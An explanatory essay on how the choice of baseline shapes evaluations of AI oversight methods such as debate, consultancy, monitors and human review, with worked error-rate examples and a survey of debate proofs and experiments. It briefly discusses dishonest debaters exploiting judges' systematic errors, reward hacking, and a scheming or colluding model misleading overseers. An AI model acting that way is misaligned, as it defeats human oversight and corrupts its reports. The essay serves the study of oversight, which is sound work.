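# Judging AI oversight against what could really be used instead: how the choice of baseline changes the result

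## What oversight techniques are compared with

AI oversight means having people or other AI systems check what an AI system produces or does. Developers need it during training, to decide which of the model's answers to reward, and again once the model is in use, when a bad answer or careless action can do harm. An oversight technique is one way of doing this checking. To find out whether a technique works, researchers compare its results with those of something else, called the baseline or comparator. They have considerable freedom in choosing it, and the same measurement can count as a success or a failure depending on the baseline.

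Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a technique for checking an AI system that knows more than its checker. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a less capable large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the debaters have read an article that the judge has not. The debaters quote passages from it, and a tool confirms that the quotations are genuine.

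A monitor is an automated checker that reads an AI system's reasoning or actions and flags problems. For example, while a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) tidies a company's files, a second model could act as the monitor, reading each command before it runs and holding back any that would delete something outside the project folder.

Human review is a familiar oversight technique. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a radiologist who corrects the errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. They judge such oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is sensible but leaves open what baseline to measure the reduction against.

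### Five comparators

The least demanding baseline is no oversight at all. Evaluators measure the harm an AI system causes when it runs unchecked, then measure it again with the checker added. This comparison shows whether the technique has any effect, which may not be a good one. Gaube and colleagues point out that human overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own, so a reviewer who keeps overruling a mostly reliable system may make matters worse. The comparison is hardly possible in training, because a model that learns from rewards needs a person or a system to provide them.

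The natural baseline for debate is an unaided judge, meaning the same person or model given the same question and candidate answers but no arguments. Without this baseline, a high score after a debate can be misleading, because the judge may have already known the answer, a person from general knowledge or a model from its training data. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes this problem and addresses it slightly differently. The experimenters recorded what judges believed about each topic beforehand and measured how the debate changed it. A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate the effect of a debate from the effect of spending longer on the question. The experiment partly addresses this, since judges who heard a single expert argue for one answer did not improve (51.25% correct before, 48.75% after).

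Some studies compare an oversight technique with a rival, meaning another technique for the same job. This shows a developer which of the two to prefer if one of them is going to be used. Debate's usual rival is consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the answer, to find which gives the best reward label for training. For monitors, *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) cites Parrack and colleagues, who measured how much better a monitor performs with probes, tools that read a model's internal activity, than without them. The weakness of comparing rival methods is that the rival may be one nobody would choose.

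Current practice is what people would keep doing without the technique. This is the baseline that matters for deciding whether to adopt it, and the comparison has to include costs, because a technique that catches slightly more errors for ten times the money may not be worth having. Current practice varies by setting. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy, except that the model isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time. Current practice is also poorly measured. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, reports that few studies test whether human oversight intercepts harmful outputs at all. Most rely on simulated conditions, and they rarely measure how often overseers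 override the system.

The last comparison is with an ideal ceiling, the score that a perfect judge or a complete answer key would produce, which shows how much room is left for improvement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge assigns the rewards, and reward hacking is when the model learns to exploit that judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Their ceiling came from a model trained on mathematics problems and rewarded using the correct answers. They acknowledge that if such answers existed for the tasks that matter, developers would use them and would not need a judge.

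Whether a ceiling is achievable can depend on what the experiment represents. In the reading tasks of the 2024 study, the ceiling was a judge who reads the whole article, which anyone could arrange by handing over the article. It counts as an ideal only because the hidden article represents knowledge that a future judge would lack and nobody could supply. How well debate appears to work in that study also depends heavily on the baseline. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. On the reading tasks, it also beat the unaided judge, but not the judge who had read the article. On the other tasks, its advantage over the unaided judge was small or absent. A reader who saw only the comparison with consultancy would judge debate much more favorably than Kenton and colleagues did, since they thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline.

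### Error rates and the share of the gap

A checker can make two kinds of mistakes, which a single accuracy figure doesn't separate. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of bad cases that it lets through. The false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of good cases that it flags or blocks. Converting either rate into a number of mistakes also requires the base rate, which is the share of all checked cases that are bad.

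At a hypothetical company, an AI system writes 1,000 code changes in a week, and 50 of them contain a security flaw, a base rate of 5%. The company's engineers currently skim every change, and someone proposes a new monitor.

| Arrangement | Flawed changes caught (of 50) | Sound changes flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 |
| Engineers skim (current practice) | 30 | 19 |
| New monitor | 35 | 95 |
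| Rival monitor | 40 | 95 |
| Perfect checker | 50 | 0 |

The new monitor misses 15 of 50 flaws (30%) and raises false alarms on 95 of 950 sound changes (10%), whichever baseline it is compared with. It looks very good compared with no check, because it stops 35 flaws that would otherwise have gone out. It looks bad compared with a perfect checker, because 15 flaws still get through. The rival monitor catches more flaws with no more false alarms, so there is no reason to buy the new one unless it is much cheaper. If the rival is not for sale, the company has to compare the new monitor with its engineers, and that comparison is close. The monitor catches five more flaws and saves some engineering hours, but it holds up 76 more sound changes. The better choice depends on how much harm flaws and delays do.

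Overall accuracy would make the monitor look worse than no check at all. With no check, the company treats 950 of the 1,000 changes correctly (95%), because most changes are sound. With the monitor, it treats 890 correctly (89%). The base rate also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Of the monitor's 130 flags, 35 are real, about 27%. If flaws were ten times rarer, 50 in 10,000, the same error rates would produce 995 false alarms alongside the same 35 catches, and only about 3% of flags would be real. A technique that looks workable on a test set in which half the cases are bad may therefore produce an overwhelming number of false alarms when bad cases are rare.

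Researchers often compress a comparison with two reference points into one number, the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) introduced "performance gap recovered", a measure of how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's error-prone labels. The baseline is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. A score of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model. With labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when an extra training term encouraged confident predictions. The paper notes that correct labels will be missing for tasks that people cannot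 evaluate, so the ceiling is useful for research but could not be used to train models on those tasks.

The ratio is useful, but it depends on the choice of performance measure, ceiling and baseline. In the code example, performance is the share of flaws caught and the ceiling is a perfect checker. The new monitor recovers 70% of the gap if the baseline is no check, 25% if it is the engineers (10 points out of a possible 40), and minus 50% if it is the rival monitor. The formula accounts for false alarms and financial cost only if the performance score already includes them.

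A small gap between baseline and ceiling can also make a small gain sound large. In the 2026 debate-training study, the baseline reached 72.6% accuracy, debate 74.7% and the ceiling 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap with a gain of about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues call the absolute effect small and put more weight on the finding that accuracy under debate held up as training went on. The share recovered also depends on the ceiling, which is itself an estimate. If the ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would rise to roughly 66%.

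A supposed ceiling can even score lower than the method being tested. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares models that learned people's preferences from weak labels with a strong model that learned from correct ones. On familiar data, one method averaged 0.11 points above this ceiling, but on data from an unfamiliar source it fell 5.45 points short. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies on test accuracy and reports the ratio only in an appendix, because the ratio's variation across weak models offered no meaningful insight. It generally seems better to report the three raw numbers first and the ratio second.

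### Demsetz and the perfect alternative

Economists debated the merits of comparing real institutions with ideal ones long before anyone needed to oversee an AI system. The classic criticism of the practice is Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969), which responds to a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that a free-enterprise economy invests too little in invention, so government or some other body outside the profit system would have to finance research. Demsetz objected that establishing this requires examining how government would actually finance research, as well as how free enterprise does. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first contestant and awards the prize to the second.

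Demsetz used the term nirvana approach for comparing an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal norm. He preferred a comparative institution approach, in which the choice is between "alternative real institutional arrangements". He also named three fallacies that the nirvana approach invites, and each has a fairly exact counterpart in arguments about AI oversight. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is rejecting a technique for its errors without examining what would replace it. The "free lunch" fallacy is faulting a checker for missing what a week of expert study would have found, when nobody is going to pay for that week. Demsetz's own example was iron ore, some of which stays in the ground because digging it up costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. The "people could be different" fallacy is designing human review around reviewers who never get tired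 or bored.

Ideals are still useful for comparison. *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) records that Demsetz accepted an ideal norm as a standard, provided that one measures every practical alternative against it and then picks the one that falls least short. Researchers can use an ideal ceiling in an oversight experiment the same way. The problem arises when they measure only one technique and treat its distance from the ceiling as a case against it.

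The economic argument applies only partly to AI oversight. Arrow had noted that markets lacked certain contracts for passing on risk, and the Fraser Institute treats their absence as a sign of success, because markets weed out whatever costs more than it is worth. It would be rash to conclude the same about missing AI checks, because the company that would have to pay for a check is often not the party that suffers when an error gets through.

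### Placebo or the best existing treatment

Medicine has rules for choosing a comparator. The standard guidance for drug trials, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), explains that a control group shows what would have happened to patients without the test treatment, or with a different treatment known to be effective. A trial against a placebo, a dummy version of the drug, shows whether the drug works. A trial against an active control, another real treatment, can show whether the drug works as well as or better than what doctors could otherwise prescribe. In AI oversight research, no oversight and the unaided judge roughly correspond to a placebo, and current practice corresponds to an active control.

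Rothman (1996), in *Placebo mania*, argued that medicine relied too heavily on placebos. In his view, placebo trials made sense when no effective treatment existed. Once an effective treatment exists, the sensible question is whether the new drug beats it, and Rothman cites the statistician Austin Bradford Hill for the view that nobody then cares how the drug compares with no treatment. According to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision of these ethical rules likewise favoured placebo trials only where no proven intervention exists.

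If a trial compares two treatments without a placebo, they will look equally good when neither works. The FDA guidance therefore calls for assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one, and recommends using both a placebo and an active control where possible. Likewise, if a new monitor only matches the current human reviewers, both might catch most problems or almost none. Finding out which requires a further comparison, either with no oversight or with cases whose right answer is known.

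### Weak baselines

A technique can look better than it is when compared with a real but weak alternative. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, examined 453 trials of cancer drugs in China and found that 60 of them (13.2%) gave the control group a treatment inferior to what clinical guidelines recommended. All 12 of the published trials with an inferior control reported a positive result, compared with 78 of the other 93, but with only 12 trials the difference could easily be due to chance. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, notes that giving a rival drug at too low a dose makes the new drug look better than it is. It also warns that "usual care" differs a great deal between clinics, so researchers need to describe what it included. The same must be true of "human review", which can mean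 studying the evidence for an hour or clicking a button after a few seconds.

Machine learning has a poor record of choosing baselines. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, looked at algorithms that track patients' health from data such as phone use, and found that about 77% of the literature made comparisons that ignored each patient's usual state. For some measures of mood, guessing that every patient is at their own average explains over 80% of the variation. An algorithm can therefore predict much better than the population average does while adding no information beyond each patient's own average. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, also cautions that a new method's advantage can be misleading if its developers did not select and tune the baseline with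 the same care. An oversight experiment runs this risk whenever researchers revise the debate prompts many times but write only one draft of the unaided judge's prompt.

Weak baselines persist partly because of incentives. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), which covers programs that solve the equations of fluid flow, attributes the problem largely to researchers' freedom in setting up comparisons and a bias towards positive results. Other things being equal, a paper with a weak baseline is more likely to be accepted by a prestigious venue.

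Current practice may be the right baseline and still be unacceptable. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. Suppose the engineers in the invented example caught only 2 flaws out of 50. A monitor that caught 5 would be a clear improvement, and the company might well be right to switch to it, but 45 flaws would still get through every week. Doing better than current practice is a reason to choose the monitor over the engineers, but it doesn't settle whether the AI system should be writing that code at all. Leaving the system switched off is also an alternative available today.

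## Proofs that assume a reliable judge

Much of the research on debate consists of proofs about an idealized version of it, and these proofs also have baselines. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a computer program that never makes a mistake but has time only for simple checks. Alone, the program can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. If one AI system gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. If two AI systems argue against each other, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long the work takes. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves is one such problem. Computer scientists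 believe that PSPACE contains far harder problems than the judge could settle alone or with one AI system's help.

Debate reaches so far because each exchange adds a layer to what the verdict can establish. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge decides for one debater, Alice, after hearing the question q, her statement x and the reply y from her opponent, Bob. Alice is sure to win if there is an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y Bob chooses. A longer debate extends the pattern:

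there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

Every PSPACE question can take this form, with a quick check H at the end. The theorem follows if both debaters play optimally, meaning they find a winning statement whenever one exists. The proof does not limit the computing power they may need to do so.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

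Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all sixteen.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15, and the judge confirms that these add up to seven.
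2. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice claims two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15.
3. Bob disputes 8 to 11. Alice claims one prime in the pair 8 and 9, and one in the pair 10 and 11.
4. Bob disputes 8 and 9. Alice has to say which of them is prime, and picks 9.
5. The judge tests 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and decides for Bob.

Because Alice's total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob can always point to an error. If she had given the true total, six, all her later counts could also have been true, and Bob would have had no way to win. Each round halves the range, so a billion billion numbers would take only about 60 rounds, and the judge would still test a single number.

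The result depends entirely on the judge getting that last test right. Irving and colleagues describe the mathematics as an analogy, and say that whether debate works in practice depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the AI systems' own abilities limit debate, but they leave open whether people are above it. One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true.

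### Debaters with limits

Later proofs mostly relax the assumptions about the debaters. In the 2018 version, an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and still beats a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. In the paper's example, an AI system drafts contracts. Paying experts to read every draft in full would be too expensive, so the debate would lead a human rater to a small, fixed number of sentences. The debaters must still be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could check in full if they had the time.

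In these protocols human judgment is an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to each question. The oracle may be random, as when raters disagree. The honest side then wins with a probability above one half, and repeating the debate can increase that probability. But such models use human judgments to define what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes. The judge can therefore be inconsistent but not consistently wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) keeps the same oracle and looks for protocols that consult it as rarely as possible.

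Obfuscated arguments pose a different problem, because they contain a flaw that neither debater could find with any feasible amount of computation. Under the usual rules Bob loses if he can't identify the flaw, so a dishonest Alice can win by making her argument complicated enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the roles to deal with this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Alice now breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. If he suspects that one of a hundred subclaims is false but can't tell which, he can give each a probability of 99%.

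The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs all hundred of its subclaims to hold is unstable, because if each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. The protocol returns no answer on unstable questions, which is safe but not useful. UK AISI does not yet know how to show that the questions developers care about are stable.

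Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, turned to the cost of judging. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single zeros or ones) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. Their main tool is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If there are s elementary steps, the judge reads about log₂(s) bits to learn which one Bob has picked, and three more for its two inputs and Alice's result:

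bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

A computation of a million steps therefore requires about 23 bits. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at around 20 for a question a million bits long, which is close to the minimum when every bit of the question matters. If checking the debate took a trillion steps, the formula would give 43 bits.

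These bits measure how much the judge reads, not how many difficult decisions a person has to make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would affect the count. They also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so their result can't simply be added to the 2023 one. The judge also has to read those few bits correctly. If the judge misread 1% of bits at random, a lying Alice could escape in up to about a fifth of 23-bit debates.

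### Errors that debaters can exploit

Developers can reduce random mistakes by repeating the debate with other judges. Systematic errors, which many people make on the same questions, do more damage because the debaters influence which question reaches the judge. Suppose the judge of the prime-number debate firmly believes that 9 is prime but is right about the other fifteen numbers, an accuracy of 94%. Alice's false answer of seven now wins every time, and if she truthfully answers six, Bob can steer the dispute to 9 and beat her.

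Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyzed this weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris proposed juries as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are largely unrelated, but can make matters worse if most jurors share a bias. If each of five jurors independently has a 30% chance of being wrong about the number 9, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. If the misconception is common enough that each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge.

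*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes another partial remedy, which lets Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, ε. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice then wins only if her argument would survive errors on any such share. Tolerating errors this way means that Alice can prove only less precise versions of some claims. If Bob could overrule one answer in sixteen, for example, she could no longer prove that there are exactly six primes below 16, but she could prove that there are at least five.

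It is hard to know what ε should be. People may rarely be wrong about the questions they normally meet but much more often wrong about the strange ones that trained debaters lead them to. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how experiments could establish ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. The safety margin would then depend on what still allows progress, and Irving acknowledges that this isn't a great option.

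The judge's errors also matter while the debaters are still learning. Most of the proofs concern a finished game with a known judge, but in training the debaters must learn what the judge accepts from its verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) constructed problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of d × k if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, k corrupted rounds add little more than k mistakes. Real training may go better than these worst cases, but they show that a low rate of judging errors does not guarantee a low error rate in the trained system.

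### Human input in a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), UK AISI set out what a developer would have to show for an AI agent that does AI research in a sealed datacenter. The developer would argue that:

- training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play;
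- debaters who play that well give wrong answers at most a small share of the time;
- continued training keeps the error rate from rising once the agent is in use;
- the agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The quality of human input matters most for the claim about wrong answers. UK AISI supports that claim by comparing debate with a procedure called M, which would work through every possible argument and counterargument and consult a simulated human judge at the end of every branch. M is an ideal comparator, since running it would take far too much computation. It is appropriate here because a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M would show that little is lost by not examining every branch. But if people are systematically wrong, M is wrong too, and a debate that matches it perfectly will reproduce the error.

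The sketch therefore requires that the simulated judges be competent, and divides this requirement into two premises.

| Premise | Proposed evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| People's own judgments contain only limited systematic error | Trial debates, scored against known answers in fields such as mathematics and checked for known biases elsewhere | Results in mathematics may not carry over, some biases may be unknown, and it is unclear how much error is acceptable |
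| The AI model that simulates people adds only limited systematic error | Tests showing that the model lacks the ability to scheme | A more capable model might misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training |

A related premise is that breaking an argument into pieces helps judges find the truth. Judges who see only the final pieces may not notice that a debater has used the same word in two senses, and prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and does not think current techniques could make the overall argument strong.

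### Proofs and available alternatives

A company choosing between debate and an hour of expert review needs to know how many errors each would let through and what each would cost. The proofs about debate provide neither, because they mostly assume a reliable judge and count only some of the costs. A constant number of human judgments could mean five or five thousand. Debate query complexity gives a definite formula, but it leaves out training the two debaters and having Alice write down every step. In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised the question of whether systems trained by debate could compete. If winning a debate takes a more capable model than knowing the answer does, these systems will be weaker than their rivals, and developers will be less likely to use the method.

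A proof can use a more realistic baseline, one that someone could actually choose instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a person who makes mistakes, and compares several small checks with one large check that takes the same effort. In its example of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), five small randomized checks meet the chosen limits on error, but the proof can't guarantee the same for a person who does the whole multiplication. The example assumes its figures for mental effort, though, and anyone applying the theorem has to supply the human error rates.

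Theorists can reply that today's alternatives are the wrong baseline for much stronger systems, because those alternatives may stop working altogether. UK AISI gives the example of a model writing code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Simple methods may also have benefited from an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalyzed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight protocols succeeding, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not.

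This is a good reason to study debate before anyone needs it, and to care about how the judge's workload grows as tasks become harder. It is a weaker reason to trust the judge, because a system that can defeat today's reviewers may also be better at finding the questions that people get wrong. Lechner and colleagues add that the advantage of future AI systems may come mostly from having learned facts that people haven't, and less from the computing power that the PSPACE result describes. The theorists' argument works best when the final question stays easy however strong the debaters become. Testing whether 9 is prime stays easy, but judging whether one step of a research plan is sound may not.

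## Debate experiments and the choice of rival method

In experiments, the judges are people or AI models that make mistakes, unlike the perfect judge that most of the proofs assume. Researchers found in 2022 that debate didn't help, in 2023 and 2024 that it could help a great deal, and since then mostly that its benefit depends on the judge and the task. Better debaters explain part of the change. Much of the rest comes from how much the experimenters chose to hide from the judge and what they compared debate with.

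### Debates about hidden stories

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The plots are invented, so general knowledge helps a judge very little.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to read stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer, with short excerpts as evidence. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the story open but no time to read it all. On questions whose wrong answer had both fooled hurried readers and looked plausible to careful ones, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Excerpts raised this to 73.3%, but excerpts with arguments raised it only to 71.7%, so adding the arguments didn't help. If the experimenters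 had compared excerpts and arguments only with the story alone, they would have seen a gain of almost four points, which they could easily have credited to debate.

The writers of those arguments had not responded to each other, so the next experiment added rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave sixteen judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges got 74.8% right with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In both experiments the baseline was a person who could consult the source. This baseline is hard to beat but realistic, because people who check a claim about a document usually have the document. Time the judges spent on arguments also left them less time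 to read the story.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could reveal only short quotations, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges started close to 50:50 on nearly every question and ended up right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter. A single expert who lied half the time therefore raised accuracy 24 percentage points above guessing, and a second expert added ten more. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the two methods performed the same. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet a good enough debater, or liar, for a difference to appear.

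A few months later, an experiment with AI debaters did find a difference. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the stories hidden and made the arguments more persuasive by generating sixteen drafts of each and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
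|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument per side (2022) | 90 seconds | 73.3% | not tested | 71.7% |
| Arguments and rebuttals (2022) | 5 minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Human debaters and judges (2023) | quotations only | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| AI debaters, AI judges (2024) | quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| AI debaters, human judges (2024) | quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. Judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, and more accurate as debaters did. This trend is better evidence for debate than any single gap in the table, because it suggests that debate could keep working as models improve. However, a consultant who has to defend a false answer half the time has unusual scope to mislead judges by being persuasive.

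All these gains depend on the tool that verifies quotations. Without it, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer was right. Kenton and colleagues noticed that, in the same results, AI judges seem to have done better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Parrish's judges had shown a similar pattern with excerpts. A search tool that finds the passages relevant to each answer may therefore be a serious rival to debate on questions like these. It would be cheaper, though whoever selects the passages can still mislead by leaving things out.

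Much of debate's lead also disappears when it is compared with a closer rival than single consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters against copies of themselves, includes double consultancy, where the judge reads a separate case for each answer but neither side replies to the other. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with single consultancy, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On harder ones, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate led single consultancy by nine points on both sets. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of that lead on the easier questions and more than half on the harder ones. Rebuttal added only the remaining 0.3 and 3.7 points.

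### When nothing is hidden

When the judge can't read the story, debate can pass information to the judge, which direct answering can't do. When the judge already has all the information, debate can only help by improving the judge's reasoning, which is closer to the benefit expected from the proofs. Six of the nine tasks that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024 gave the judge all the information. These tasks covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images.

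On the five text-only tasks among them, the benefit over direct answering depended on the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the debaters throughout.

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better answering alone than after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two mid-strength judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. This is reasonable, but it leaves one positive result, which would not remain statistically significant after a correction for testing four judges.

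They also read twelve debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winning argument. The proofs rule out this kind of failure by assuming a reliable judge.

Direct answering is harder to beat when computation is taken into account, because it takes only one call to one model. The debates in this study ran for three rounds with two debaters, and each speech was the best of four drafts, so the debaters produced 24 drafts before the judge read anything. Most of that effort seems to have been unnecessary, because one round did about as well as three, and one draft about as well as four. But even the shortest debate requires two speeches, and the improvement on these tasks was small or absent.

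### Who chooses the consultant's side

Debate's win over consultancy on all nine tasks sounds stronger than it is, because a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends.

A judge who believes every consultant would be right on 50 of 100 questions if sides were assigned at random (assigned consultancy). If the AI consultant instead chose its side (open consultancy) and picked the right answer 90% of the time, the same judge, just as gullible as before, would be right on 90. If debate got 75 right, it would be 25 points better than assigned consultancy and 15 points worse than open consultancy.

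The same thing happens with a more careful judge. Let r be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, t the chance that the judge believes a consultant who is right, and f the chance that the judge believes one who is wrong. Then:

accuracy = r × t + (1 − r) × (1 − f)

A judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.5 scores 70% when sides are assigned (r = 0.5) and 86% when the consultant is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9). Debate, at 75%, again beats the first score but not the second.

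The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued for the tougher baseline in *Open consultancy* (2024). In his version, the AI system is trained to pick an answer and justify it, and is rewarded according to how convincing the judge finds the justification. After training, the developer uses whichever answer the system picks. Because this is simpler than debate, Roger thinks anyone proposing debate should first show that debate does better.

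A scheming system, one that secretly works against its overseers, might choose the wrong answer on purpose. Roger replies that if true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, a system trained to be convincing will learn to argue for the truth whatever its motives. If they are not easier to argue for, assigned consultancy can't do better than chance either.

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when judges are erratic. To put invented numbers on his example, suppose judges rate the case for a true answer 6 out of 10 on average and the case for a false one 5, but individual ratings vary widely. A debate depends on one pair of ratings, so it is barely better than guessing. A consultant that has learned the averages always does best by picking the true answer. Roger admits that the assumptions are somewhat unrealistic, particularly that the consultant can't predict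 how individual ratings will vary. He still gave a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY.

A researcher who had worked on the earlier debate experiments defended the coin toss in a comment on Roger's post. Assigned consultancy, the researcher said, was meant to measure how much a judge learns from each method, not to be used in practice. Learning is easiest to see when the judge starts from 50:50. If the judge can score 90% by deferring to the AI system, a good method and a useless one will look much alike. The researcher added that debaters can choose their answers too, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is a useful "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. For people asking how best to use an expert they don't trust, he still wanted debate compared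 with the best available alternative. That distinction seems right, so a win over assigned consultancy is useful for debugging but doesn't show that debate is the best way to use an untrusted expert.

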